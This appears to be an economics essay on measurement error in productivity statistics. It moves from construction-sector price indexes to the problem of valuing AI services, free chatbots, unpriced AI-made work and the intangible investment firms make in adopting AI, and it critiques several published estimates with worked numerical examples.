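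Floor area is the better unit, but it still counts a square foot built in 1990 the same as one built in 2020, which leaves out extra bathrooms, better insulation and stronger framing. If the Oster estimate is right and each square foot improved by 0.8 per cent a year, single-family productivity grew by about 1.3 per cent a year. This growth figure is probably too high, because part of the 0.8 per cent may reflect features that come with larger houses.

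The apartment count is harder to reconcile with other evidence. BLS estimates imply that output per hour in multifamily housing construction rose about 2.6-fold between 1987 and 2016, yet floor area per employee did not grow significantly after 1990. Unless the quality of each square foot improved greatly, at least one of these figures must be badly wrong.

Garcia and Molloy also used physical counts to estimate productivity in each state. They multiplied the number of single-family building permits by the average floor area of new houses, divided by all construction workers, and added 0.8 per cent a year for unmeasured quality. Productivity still fell by an average of 0.6 per cent a year from 1980 to 2019. Growth was near or below zero in about 80 per cent of states, and ranged from about −3 to +2 per cent a year. This measure may overstate the decline because the denominator includes people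 who repair roofs or build offices, but an error in the national price index can't explain the decline.

### Why studies of single tasks disagree

Another way to avoid price indexes is to measure how long particular jobs take. Goodrum's *Technical Change and Its Impact on Construction Productivity* describes a study in which he and his colleagues compared output per hour in 1976 and 1998 for 200 tasks from three estimating manuals. The average gain was 31 per cent. Potter's *Labor Productivity in Construction* (2025) reports that, across 40 tasks from R.S. Means guides going back to 1954, workers on average installed material no faster than before.

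| Study | What it measures | Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodrum, R.S. Means | 100 tasks | 1976–98 | 0.8% |
| Goodrum, Richardson | 50 tasks | 1976–98 | 1.2% |
| Goodrum, Dodge | 50 tasks | 1976–98 | 1.8% |
| Goodrum, later sample | 100 tasks | 1977–2004 | 0.47% |
| Potter | 40 tasks | from 1954 | about 0 |
| Potter, citing BLS and estimating guides | hours per 100 sq ft of house | 1962 to recent years | about 0 |

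The last row compares 85 hours of labour per 100 square feet in 1962 with about 86.5 today. The figure was 82 in 1969. The two older figures come from a BLS study and the recent one comes from estimating guides, so small differences between the two sources mean little.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of manual. Potter used only R.S. Means, the manual that gave the smallest gain in Goodrum's study. Goodrum's average also depends on which tasks the study sampled, because it did not weight tasks by how often builders perform them. Site work such as excavation, where machines became much more powerful, improved by 83.5 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for roofing and insulation and 0.2 per cent for electrical work. A sample with less site work and more electrical work would have shown a much smaller gain. Goodrum also points out that 1976 was a year of stagflation and excess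 capacity, which makes it a doubtful starting point.

The studies also handle changes in the work differently. Goodrum's team chose tasks whose scope had not changed, so their figures leave out any extra tasks that builders have taken on since 1976. A measure of hours per square foot counts the hours spent on the extra work but not what that work achieves. Potter uses the example of an outside wall, which now needs more metal ties and anchors to withstand wind and earthquakes. Framing 100 square feet of such a wall may take longer than it did in the 1960s even if the carpenters are faster at every step. The true change in productivity could easily lie between the two kinds of estimate.

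### How nail guns can leave the industry figure flat

Nail guns became widely available in the 1980s and, according to research that Garcia and Molloy cite, cut the cost of installing nails by about half. They replaced hammers in wood and plastics work, yet the tasks of that kind in Goodrum's sample improved by only 7.7 per cent over 22 years.

Suppose a house takes 2,000 hours to build and workers spend 100 of them driving nails. A nail gun halves that time, so the house now takes 1,950 hours:

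2,000 ÷ 1,950 = 1.026

A nail gun that doubles productivity in a 100-hour task saves 50 hours on a 2,000-hour house, which raises productivity for the whole house by 2.6 per cent. If builders take ten years to adopt it, it adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over that decade and nothing afterwards. If a new building code then requires another 50 hours of work on wall anchors and insulation, the house takes 2,000 hours again. Houses per worker show no gain, even though the nail gun still saves 50 hours. Productivity figures would show the gain if they were adjusted with a price index that gave full credit for the stronger, warmer house, but not if the index gave no credit.

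Extra work of this kind could offset much of the gain from new technology. Goldman Sachs estimates that technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to US construction productivity growth since 1965 and that tighter regulation has subtracted 0.7. These figures come from statistical comparisons between industries and countries, so they are quite uncertain. The average time from start to completion of a single-family house rose from 6.2 months in the mid-1980s to 7.0 in 2019. Garcia and Molloy take this as further evidence of weak productivity, but waiting for an inspector can add months to a project without using many hours of labour.

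### Workers the statistics miss

Official statistics probably undercount construction workers, because they miss many who are undocumented. Garcia and Molloy cite an estimate that the unauthorised immigrant population tripled from 1990 to 2017. If the undercount grew, true hours rose faster than measured hours, and true productivity growth was even lower than the official figure.

Nobody knows the size of this effect, but a simple calculation shows how it could matter. If the statistics missed 5 per cent of construction hours in 1987 and 10 per cent in 2019, measured productivity growth would be too high by

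ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 32 years = 0.17 points a year

That would cancel about a quarter of the largest correction for price errors.

Subcontractors are a smaller problem for the construction sector's figures than for those of the industries within it, because hours worked for a plumbing firm count as construction hours even though they don't appear on the housebuilder's payroll. But subcontractors' hours seem to be missing from Goolsbee and Syverson's physical counts. The counts average 7,120 square feet per employee, which at 86.5 hours per 100 square feet would take more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. People outside the housebuilders' payrolls must be doing most of the work.

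This makes the level of floor area per employee almost meaningless. The trend is also wrong if housebuilders changed how much work they contracted out. This effect seems small for single-family housing, where including subcontractors barely changed the BLS estimate of cycle-adjusted growth, but including them nearly halved the estimate for multifamily housing.

### When the error would have had to grow

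Garcia and Molloy's quality tests begin in 1987, so they can't explain why construction productivity turned down about twenty years earlier. Under Goolsbee and Syverson's timing test, an error in the price index could explain the downturn only if the error grew enough at that time. To turn true growth of 2 per cent a year into a measured decline of 1 per cent, the error would have had to jump from zero to 3 percentage points a year and stay there.

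If unmeasured quality explained the whole post-1970 gap between construction prices and the GDP deflator, a building from 2020 would have to be about 2.7 times as good as one from 1970 with the same recorded features. Unmeasured quality would also have had to start improving much faster in the late 1960s.

Goolsbee and Syverson argue that better materials or more skilled workers would have raised builders' input prices, which did not rise faster than prices in general. This argument is weaker than it appears, because a good price index for materials counts a switch from laminate to granite as a larger quantity of materials and so need not rise. Builders' spending is more informative. If builders had been using better materials, purchased inputs should have taken a growing share of their revenue, but the share fell from 60.5 per cent in the early 1950s to 48.9 per cent in the last five years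 of the data. Less use of subcontractors could explain part of the fall.

A long-run physical count also suggests that the downturn was real. D'Amico and colleagues found that the number of homes built per construction worker was flat from 1900 to 1940, rose rapidly after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. The count uses no price index but turns down at about the same time as the official productivity figures, so an error in the price index is unlikely to have created the turning point. The fall could still reflect a shift of workers from housebuilding into other construction.

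Weak construction productivity growth in other countries is less helpful for testing the figures. Goolsbee and Syverson report that construction productivity fell in 16 of 29 countries between 1996 and 2019, and Garcia and Molloy treat similar international results as evidence against measurement error. But statisticians everywhere struggle to measure the quality of buildings, so they could be making the same mistake in many countries.

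### Checks to reuse for AI

Four of these checks would also help someone judge a claim that official statistics understate AI's effect on productivity.

1. Bound the bias. Estimate the largest plausible error in the price index, then multiply it by the share of output that the index deflates. A 5-point error in an index covering 2 per cent of output changes total growth by only 0.1 points. Differences in quality between products on sale today are a poor guide to the maximum error when the whole range improves quickly, as it does with AI models.

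2. Count something physical, and check whether the unit has changed. A company could count the customer enquiries that its staff resolve per hour. If a chatbot starts answering the easy ones, the staff will resolve fewer per hour even if AI also helps them with the hard ones.

3. Look at input prices. If the price of a service rises much faster than wages and the other costs of providing it, then productivity fell, profit margins widened or the index is missing better quality. If costs rose just as fast, there may be nothing to explain.

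4. Ask when the error grew. Someone who thinks that bad software prices are hiding an AI boom needs to show that the prices became less accurate as AI spread.

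## Checking the price indexes for AI services and for work done with AI

The United States has no official price index for AI services. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) write in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that every product category in BEA's tables that contains AI also contains other products, and that BEA would probably need private data to estimate AI prices. AI software therefore shares a price index with ordinary software. That index fell by 1.8 per cent a year from 2007 to 2022 (Fleming 2024).

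The economist Anton Korinek and the data scientist Patrick McKelvey think the price of AI services has been falling by about 94 per cent a year. If a company's AI sales stay at $100 million from one year to the next, its real output grows by about 2 per cent when calculated with the official software price index and sixteenfold when calculated with theirs.

### From token prices to real output

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected token prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of AI models. They matched the models with their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, turned the prices into an index in four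 steps:

1. Group the models into tiers by benchmark score. In each tier, find the cheapest model's price for a million prompt tokens (the text that a user sends in).
2. Compare each tier's price with the month before, and average the changes with a Fisher index, the same geometric mean that the Census Bureau uses for new houses. A new tier waits a month to enter, because it has no earlier price.
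3. Multiply the monthly changes together. The result falls by about 97 per cent a year, or 35-fold.
4. Correct for longer answers. Models' answers to benchmark questions were getting about 2.2 times longer each year, so the same question took more tokens.

Suppose the price of the cheapest basic model falls from $1.00 to $0.80 in a month and that of the cheapest advanced model from $10 to $7, and customers spend equal amounts on each. The index falls by about 25 per cent. A more capable tier that opens at $30 that month does not affect the index yet. After twelve such falls in a row, the index is at 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03 of its starting level, a drop of 97 per cent.

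For spending, Korinek and McKelvey worked from the supply side. They converted data centres' electricity use into hours of work by AI chips and multiplied the hours by rental prices. This gives $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025. They assume that half of the computing went on inference, which means running finished models for users, and half on training and research. For 2024, the arithmetic is:

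- Price of an answer: 2.2 ÷ 35 = 0.063 of the year before, a fall of about 94 per cent, or 16-fold
- Spending on inference: 2.45 times the year before
- Real inference output: 2.45 × 16 = 39 times the year before

Physical computing capacity rose only 3.1-fold, so each unit would have had to produce about 12.5 times as much as a year earlier.

For training, Korinek and McKelvey use a slower estimate of technical progress and get 8.8 times as much output. They then average the two growth rates and get 24 times as much output for AI production as a whole, which is where their headline growth rate of over 2,000 per cent a year comes from. With equal spending on both activities, a Fisher index of quantities would give about 18.5 times. The choice of formula hardly matters at ordinary growth rates, but here the Fisher index lowers the estimate by almost a quarter.

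### Testing the 94 per cent

The index is accurate only if two models with the same benchmark score are equivalent products, and buyers don't treat them that way. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which any company with enough chips can download and run, cost 87 to 90 per cent less than closed models with similar scores. Yet open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at about 45 per cent in August 2025 and was back to 25 per cent by December. Buyers of closed models may be paying for reliability, privacy or support, or for abilities that the benchmarks don't test.

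When an open model enters a tier at $0.20 and the closed model there costs $2.00, the index drops by 90 per cent. This drop is correct if the two models are equally good, but if the open model is cheaper only because it is worse, the price for a given quality hasn't fallen.

This could still account for only part of the decline, because a constant price gap between open and closed models doesn't make the index fall year after year. Suppose that over two years the cheapest model in every tier changed from closed to open, and that the whole tenfold price difference reflected worse quality. The 35-fold annual fall compounds to 1,225-fold over two years. Dividing by ten leaves 122-fold, or 11-fold a year. With longer answers also corrected for, removing the quality difference reduces the annual price fall from 94 per cent to 80 per cent.

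Korinek and McKelvey estimated spending from computing costs but took prices from what customers pay, so their output estimate depends on profit margins. If margins shrink, sales grow more slowly than costs, and their method overstates output. They assume margins are stable but say they have little data on them. Correcting for a fall in selling prices from 2.0 to 1.5 times computing costs would lower the estimate by a quarter.

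| Assumption | Real inference output in 2024, compared with 2023 |
|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey's estimate | 39 times |
| Selling prices fall from 2.0 to 1.5 times computing costs | 29 times |
| Worse quality explains a tenfold price fall over two years | 12 times |
| Inference becomes more efficient only as fast as training | 9 times |
| Prices stay flat, like the average price paid per token | 2.4 times |

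The last row is too low, because the average price stayed flat while customers moved to better models. The other rows are also only illustrations, but they suggest that real output grew several times faster than spending and that the figure of 39 is not at all precise.

The correction for longer answers is also rough, because it multiplies the price of prompts by the growing length of answers. If someone pastes in a long contract and asks for a one-line answer, making that answer 2.2 times longer barely changes the bill, so the correction is too large for that job. It would be too small for other jobs if the price of answers fell more slowly than the price of prompts. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They are mostly app developers, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use.

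Even if the price index were perfect, 39 times as much output would not necessarily be worth 39 times as much. Korinek and McKelvey also estimate an "AI GDP", the value that AI computing adds after subtracting the cost of inputs such as electricity. They put it at $251 billion in 2025, or $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, which is about the size of the US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. A lawyer might pay $20 for a summary of a case but wouldn't pay $780 for 39 of them.

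*Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, similarly objects that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users. The OpenRouter data give this some support. In December 2025 about 90 per cent of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, although the best model scored over 0.7. For many jobs, buyers apparently didn't think the extra ability was worth its price.

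The index also has an error in the other direction. A new tier enters the index only in its second month, so the index leaves out the gain from the arrival of an ability that no earlier model had. This may be the most valuable improvement for a company that can suddenly automate a task.

Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They also disclose that Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, although he did this research as a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how large the AI economy looks. But outsiders can inspect the assumptions and change them, as in the table above.

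### When a bank buys the AI

A better price index for AI doesn't necessarily change GDP. Suppose that in each of two years, a bank sells $100 million of services to households and buys $10 million of AI services from a company that has no purchased inputs. Hours worked and the bank's own prices don't change. In the second year the true price of AI halves, so the bank gets twice as much AI for its $10 million, but the official index doesn't record the fall.

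| Year two, at year-one prices | AI price index flat | AI price index falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's real output | $10 million | $20 million |
| Bank's real purchases of AI | $10 million | $20 million |
| Bank's real value added | $90 million | $80 million |
| GDP | $100 million | $100 million |

Correcting the index doubles the AI company's measured productivity and lowers the bank's by 11 per cent. GDP stays the same because households receive the same banking services. The bank's lower figure is justified because it used twice as much AI to produce the same output.

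TFP corrections cancel in the same way. Taking 10 points off AI price growth adds 10 points to the AI company's TFP growth and takes 1 point off the bank's, because AI is a tenth of the bank's costs. The AI company's Domar weight (sales divided by GDP) is 0.1 and the bank's is 1, so the effects on the national figure are +1 and −1. (With a sixteenfold price fall, the method in the table would give the bank a real value added of minus $60 million. Statisticians reduce this problem by updating their base prices often, but such fast price changes strain any method.)

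If the bank uses the AI to serve more customers, GDP should rise, but the rise depends on how statisticians measure banking, not on the price index for AI. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI's unmeasured quality could have added at most 2 percentage points to US GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The effect would be that large only if the improvements passed directly into final output and were missed by the price indexes for banking, insurance and everything else that businesses make with AI. They don't claim that this has happened, and say that AI mismeasurement is not yet large enough to change headline figures materially.

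They expect this to change if AI begins to replace workers instead of helping them. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages rather than with the price of last year's AI, so prices might stop falling and more of the growth in AI capacity would appear in GDP. A price index for 2024 and 2025 can't test this forecast about how AI will be used.

Correcting the price does change GDP when the AI goes to a final buyer:

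- **Households.** If consumers buy the $10 million of AI as chatbot subscriptions, real consumption doubles and no other industry's value added falls.
- **Foreign buyers.** Real exports double too. But if the buyer is a British bank, Britain's real imports also double, so the correction lowers British GDP.
- **Investors.** If the bank buys a licence lasting several years, real investment doubles, and less of the bank's later growth counts as TFP.

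Brookings' *Counting AI* describes vendors adding AI features to packaged office software without raising the price. Unless statisticians treat the new features as a price cut, measured real investment doesn't change.

A rough bound is possible for these cases. Suppose AI services worth 0.1 per cent of GDP go to final buyers and the official index misses the whole sixteenfold fall in price:

0.1% × ln(16) = 0.28 percentage points of GDP growth a year

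With the more cautious fivefold fall, the error is 0.16 points. Either error would be large compared with average US TFP growth of 0.65 per cent a year. Someone claiming a large effect on GDP therefore needs to show how much AI goes to final buyers, as well as how fast its price is falling.

### Work valued at its cost

Statistics can also miss what people make with AI. The clearest case is own-account software, which a company writes for itself and which therefore has no selling price. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a chapter of its methods handbook, BEA values this software at the cost of producing it. To find the quantity, BEA divides that cost by a weighted average of packaged-software prices and an index of input costs, mainly programmers' pay. It lowers the cost index to allow for rising productivity, but bases the adjustment mainly on productivity growth in general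 rather than on programmers' productivity growth.

Suppose an airline has ten programmers who write ten internal programs a year for $1,000,000. The next year their pay rises by 3 per cent, and an AI tool, whose cost can be ignored here, lets them write 20 programs of the same quality.

- Production cost: $1,030,000, up 3 per cent
- Input-cost index: 3% pay growth − 1% general productivity growth = +2%
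- Packaged-software prices: −2%
- Deflator, with equal weights: 0%
- Measured real investment: up 3 per cent
- Number of programs: up 100 per cent

If the airline instead keeps writing ten programs and halves its programming staff, measured investment falls by almost half. This happens because, as with the garages, deflating costs by input prices mostly measures inputs. The productivity adjustment and the packaged-software prices capture only part of the gain from better methods.

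This error passes the timing test that construction's price errors failed. The method has been in use for years, but the error grows whenever programmers' productivity starts to rise faster than overall productivity. If AI suddenly made programmers more productive, the error would grow just when people were looking for AI's effect.

BEA applies the same kind of productivity-adjusted cost index to business research and development. An AI company that learned to train an equally good model for a third of the cost would therefore seem to have done much less research.

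Services sold to customers are a mixed case. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, list the price data behind BEA's industry output figures in three different years:

| Industry | 2004 | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head offices | Wages | Wages | Producer prices |
| Administrative and waste services | Wages, consumer and producer prices | Wages, consumer and producer prices | Consumer and producer prices |
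| Accounting, consulting and similar services | Wages and producer prices | Wages and producer prices | Consumer and producer prices, R&D indexes |
| Computer systems design | BEA software indexes | BEA software indexes | BEA software indexes |

BEA had largely stopped deflating office work by wages before generative AI arrived, so fewer gains should now disappear this way. Computer systems design is an important exception, since the indexes for custom software still depend partly on programmers' pay. Some of the consumer price indexes in the last column, including the ones for life insurance and for banking services that customers don't pay for directly, are also based on input costs. In 2010 BEA used employees' hours to measure the output of savings institutions and other non-commercial banks, so their measured productivity could not rise.

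A producer price index helps measure productivity only if it tracks the price of the service rather than the price of the time spent on it. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes three hours to review a contract. With AI the review takes one hour, and the client pays $300 instead of $900. If the index tracks hourly fees, the lawyer's measured output and hours both fall by two-thirds, so measured productivity doesn't change. If it tracks the price of reviewing a contract, measured output stays the same and measured productivity triples.

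Government casework is a simple example of the problem. Suppose 100 officials decide 50,000 benefit claims a year, and with AI they decide 65,000. A statistician who measures output by the officials' pay, adjusted for wage growth, records no change, while one who counts decisions records a 30 per cent rise. If the agency instead keeps deciding 50,000 claims and cuts its staff to 77, measured output based on pay falls by 23 per cent even though the public receives the same service.

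Britain's Office for National Statistics measures much of the output of health and education by counting activities, such as treatments given and pupils taught, but has traditionally assumed that output equals inputs for services such as defence. The same gains from AI can therefore show up in the statistics for one British public service but not another, or in Britain's statistics but not those of the United States. Counts can also mislead, because 65,000 hasty decisions may be worth less than 50,000 careful ones, so they should be read alongside a measure of quality, such as the share of decisions overturned on appeal.

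### Comparing consumer and producer prices

The strongest evidence that US statisticians still miss quality improvements comes from computers and other manufactured goods. Atalay and colleagues found that two official price indexes for similar products often differ. The consumer spending index relies mostly on the prices households pay, while the deflators for manufacturers' output rely on producer prices. From 1997 to 2023, television prices fell by 15.4 per cent a year on the consumer index, but the deflator for audio and video equipment manufacturing fell by only 1.1 per cent a year.

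Atalay and colleagues think the main reason is that BLS adjusts consumer prices for quality more thoroughly than producer prices. It uses hedonic methods for 36 of 273 basic items in the consumer price index but for only three categories of producer prices: computers, microprocessors and broadband. It began using them for the last two only in 2016 and 2018.

To compare the indexes across the economy, the four economists built a producer-side price for each kind of consumer spending from the output deflators and import prices of the products in it. For durable goods, these prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than the consumer index. The economists did not add the full 2.6 points to productivity growth, because a computer maker, for example, also buys chips and equipment. If the price indexes for those inputs also miss quality improvements, the maker has been using more inputs than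 the statistics show. As with the bank, correcting input prices offsets part of the productivity gain.

| Industry | Error in measured TFP growth, 1997–2023, points a year |
|---|---|
| Audio and video equipment | 8.74 too low |
| Communications equipment | 5.94 too low |
| Computers and peripherals | 4.22 too low |
| Semiconductors and components | 3.49 too low |
| All computers and electronics | 5.51 too low |
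| Durable goods | 1.38 too low |
| Nondurable goods | 0.35 too low |
| All manufacturing | 0.65 too low |
| Outside manufacturing | 0.25 too high |

The last row shows the same effect as the banking example, but on a national scale. Offices, shops and hospitals use better computers than the statistics record, so part of their apparent efficiency came from the equipment. Most US output comes from outside manufacturing, so an error of 0.25 points in those sectors could cancel much of the manufacturing correction in the national figure.

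These estimates depend on the consumer index being right. It might overstate quality improvements, though Atalay and colleagues note that detailed studies of particular electronic products also found too little quality adjustment in producer prices. Retailers' margins rose slightly over the period, so falling markups probably don't explain the gap between consumer and producer prices. The assumed error in import prices has a larger effect on the estimates. If import prices miss 2.5 times as much quality improvement as domestic producer prices, rather than 1.5 times, the estimated manufacturing error shrinks from 0.65 to 0.44 points. An earlier draft, by Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), put the error for durable goods at 1.7 points instead of 1.4.

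The correction doesn't explain why manufacturing productivity slowed. The error would have had to grow after 2009, but for durable goods it shrank slightly, from an average of 1.45 points a year to 1.31. Corrected TFP growth in manufacturing still drops from 2.0 per cent a year to 0.5.

The errors can still mislead anyone studying which industries gain from new technology. A follow-up paper, *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation-Productivity Relationships* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026), compared industries' research spending and patents with their later TFP growth. Correcting the deflators roughly doubled the estimated relationship. A comparison of AI use with measured productivity across industries could understate the relationship for the same reason, particularly if it includes electronics manufacturers.

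The method would be difficult to extend to AI hardware because it needs a consumer price for comparison, and companies, rather than the households that buy televisions and laptops, buy nearly all the specialised chips and servers in AI data centres. Correcting the prices of this hardware by the error found for consumer electronics would mean assuming that statisticians miss as much quality improvement in data-centre chips as in laptops.

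## Estimating AI output that has no recorded price

A price index can only correct the value of things people buy, and much of what AI produces is never sold. Households use free chatbots and write documents they would once have paid a professional to write. Firms spend months reorganising their work around AI without selling the result. To value any of this, economists have to find a substitute for the missing price, and their choice can make the estimate many times larger or smaller.

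### Free AI services for households

Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users. They put the paying share at around 3 per cent, though 15.5 million is nearly 4 per cent of 400 million. Free use is missing from household consumption. Subscribers' fees may help to pay for the free service, but they count in GDP as the subscribers' own spending.

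Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to estimate the value of a free AI service. Statisticians could count what the service costs to provide, use surveys and experiments to find out what it is worth to people, or apply the price of the paid version. Priced at $20 a month, free use of ChatGPT worldwide would be worth about $92 billion a year. That is probably far too high, because the free version does less and many of its users would presumably not pay $20 for the paid one.

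In *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, two BEA economists and a colleague from the Philadelphia Fed value free content at the cost of providing it (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026). They treat free content as barter, in which a household receives a service in exchange for watching advertisements or handing over personal data. With a free chatbot, they assume that the company is marketing its paid version.

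Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on a free chatbot that gets 60 per cent of its use from households and 40 per cent from businesses. The method adds $60 million to consumption, and the same amount to household income as payment for people's attention and data. The other $40 million raises the AI company's output and its business users' inputs equally, so it cancels out of GDP.

Suppose the company spends the same amount the next year, but the price of AI content falls by 41 per cent. Households' real consumption of the chatbot rises from $60 million to $60 million ÷ 0.59 = $102 million, so all of the measured growth comes from the fall in the price index.

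The 41 per cent is Nakamura and colleagues' own estimate for 2022–25, and it rests on thin evidence. They had no prices for free AI, so they used a finding that the datasets for training AI models double in size every eight months. If the price of AI software falls as fast as the datasets grow, it drops to 35 per cent of its previous level in a year. Averaging that with a roughly stable price for cloud computing gives

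√(0.35 × 1.00) = 0.59

But a chatbot trained on twice as much text isn't necessarily twice as useful. The estimate could also understate growth in AI output, since Korinek and McKelvey's price index for paid AI services falls much faster.

| Period | Added to real GDP growth, points a year | Added to private business TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 0.04 | about 0 |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
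| 2022–25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The 0.22-point estimate covers free television, newspapers, web searches and company websites as well as AI, although the title of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, makes it easy to credit AI with all of it. Together, these services cost $1,489 billion to provide in 2025. If the other free content had kept adding 0.09 points a year, AI would account for about 0.13 points.

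Nakamura and colleagues estimate that free content added 0.15 percentage points a year to real GDP growth over 2015–25 but only 0.03 points to growth in current dollars, so the real contribution depends mostly on the price indexes. They call the estimates preliminary and say that the results rely on strong assumptions about prices. Still, the figures suggest that free AI could have a meaningful but modest effect on growth.

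### Work that people no longer pay for

The term "dark output" comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* and means AI-enabled value that official statistics miss or badly distort. SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm that sells its subscribers data on which tasks AI could take over. One of its examples is a basic will, which once cost $400, later $150, and now costs about $0.50 with AI.

Suppose a law office spends 200 hours a year writing 100 wills, which it sells for $400 each, and 300 hours on other services, which it sells for $60,000. The next year, all 100 customers write their wills with AI, paying $50 in total. The lawyers either work fewer hours or find other clients at the same rate. For simplicity, this example leaves out purchased inputs and the AI company's hours.

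| | Before AI | Lawyers work less | Lawyers find other clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 500 | 300 | 500 |
| Measured output | $100,000 | $60,050 | $100,050 |
| Measured output per hour | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Output if an AI will counts as a $400 will | $100,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Output per hour on that basis | $200 | $333 | $280 |

Everyone still has a will, but measured productivity doesn't change in either case. If the lawyers work less, measured output falls by 40 per cent. Coyle and Poquiz also describe how AI could make people better off while measured output declines.

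A price index could in principle record the gain by treating the AI-written will as the same product as a lawyer's, but 99.9 per cent cheaper. But statisticians who survey law firms see only the wills that lawyers still write. If those are the complicated ones, average fees may even rise.

Valuing the AI will at $400 is generous, though, because a lawyer also gives advice and may notice that a clause won't work, and the customer now spends her own time answering the chatbot's questions. GDP also leaves out most other services people provide for themselves, such as cooking and childcare. SemiAnalysis cites the economist Margaret Reid's 1934 test, under which unpaid work is productive if someone could pay another person to do it. Under that test, cooking and childcare belong in the total along with the AI will.

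Valuing unpaid time is difficult too. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 76 billion hours in 2016 making amateur online content, such as posts and videos. They value this time at $113 billion using the value of an hour spent watching television commercials, $1.5 trillion using the average wage, or $2.5 trillion using professional programmers' pay. Valuing the time people save by using AI at home would present the same problem.

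SemiAnalysis expects that most dark output will eventually be work that nobody would have paid for before, such as a literature review that once cost $2,000 and now costs $2. The old price overstates the value of this work. A researcher who runs 50 such reviews hasn't gained $100,000, because she wasn't willing to pay $2,000 for even one. Each review is worth between $2 and $2,000 to her, and the fiftieth is probably worth much closer to $2 than the first is.

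Another of the firm's examples is simply wrong about GDP. A company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI. According to SemiAnalysis, GDP falls by $9,990. But the service was an intermediate input. If the company sells $100,000 of goods to households in both years, and its suppliers buy nothing from other firms, then:

- Before: $90,000 of value added at the company + $10,000 at the HR provider = $100,000
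- After: $99,990 at the company + $10 at the AI provider = $100,000

GDP stays the same, or rises if the HR provider's staff find other work. The fall that SemiAnalysis describes happens when a household or another final buyer stops paying, as with the will.

SemiAnalysis's headline total of $1.5 trillion should be read with even more caution. It is the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly take over or help with. The firm itself describes the total as "exposed labor, not missing output", and says that most of its evidence shows AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

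To get from there to missing GDP, one needs to know how much of the work AI really does and how much of that people used to buy as final customers. If AI did a tenth of the work, and a fifth of that tenth had previously gone to final buyers who now do it themselves, the missing output would be

$1.5 trillion × 0.1 × 0.2 = $30 billion

or about 0.1 per cent of US GDP. Both fractions are guesses, but the total would have to survive some multiplication of this kind before anyone could add it to GDP.

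SemiAnalysis also looks for indirect signs in employment and wages. It finds that in the sectors most exposed to AI, employment is falling and wages are rising relative to the rest of the economy. It suggests that average pay in these sectors is rising because lower-paid junior staff make up a smaller share of the workforce. But any cut in junior hiring would produce this pattern, whether AI had taken over the work or firms had just stopped doing it.

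### Investment in new ways of working

Firms that adopt AI also have to retrain staff and redesign procedures. They may build collections of prompts or tests to check the AI's work. Brookings points out that accounting rules treat most of this spending as a running cost, even though the results may be useful for years.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how such intangible capital distorts TFP. At first, people spend time creating assets that the statistics don't count as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the assets help to produce ordinary output, but the statistics don't count them as inputs, so measured productivity growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J. In its simplest form, the equation is

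measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (R ÷ Y) × gK − (Z ÷ Y) × gI

where:

- Y is output.
- R is the income that unmeasured intangible capital earns, and gK is the growth rate of that capital.
- Z is the value of unmeasured intangible investment, and gI is its growth rate.

Each term is a share of output times a growth rate, so it expresses a change as a fraction of output. The first term is the increase in what intangible capital contributes to production, and the second is the increase in intangible investment.

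For example, an accountancy firm with 100 staff sells $10 million of work a year. In year two, ten of the staff spend all their time redesigning the firm's work around AI and create a system worth $1 million. In year three they return to client work, and the system adds $0.3 million a year to sales. Hours and ordinary capital stay the same throughout, and the example leaves out purchased inputs and wear on the system.

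| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10.0m | $9.0m | $10.3m | $10.3m |
| Unmeasured investment in the new system | 0 | $1.0m | 0 | 0 |
| Unmeasured contribution of the system | 0 | 0 | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Measured TFP growth | | −10.0% | +14.4% | 0% |
| True TFP growth | | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The equation gives the same errors:

- Year 2: 0 − (1.0 ÷ 10.0) = −10.0 per cent
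- Year 3: (0.3 ÷ 9.0) − (−1.0 ÷ 9.0) = +14.4 per cent

True TFP growth is zero throughout. The staff were as productive as before in year two, when they were building the system, and the extra sales in year three came from more capital. Most of the 14.4 per cent comes from the ten people going back to their usual work. In a whole economy, firms would reorganise at different times, so the dip and rebound would be much smaller and more gradual.

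The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse for poor figures. If the new system had turned out to be useless, the figures for year two would have been the same, but the 10 per cent fall would have been accurate. A weak productivity figure therefore can't show that firms are building valuable intangible capital, which has to be established with separate evidence.

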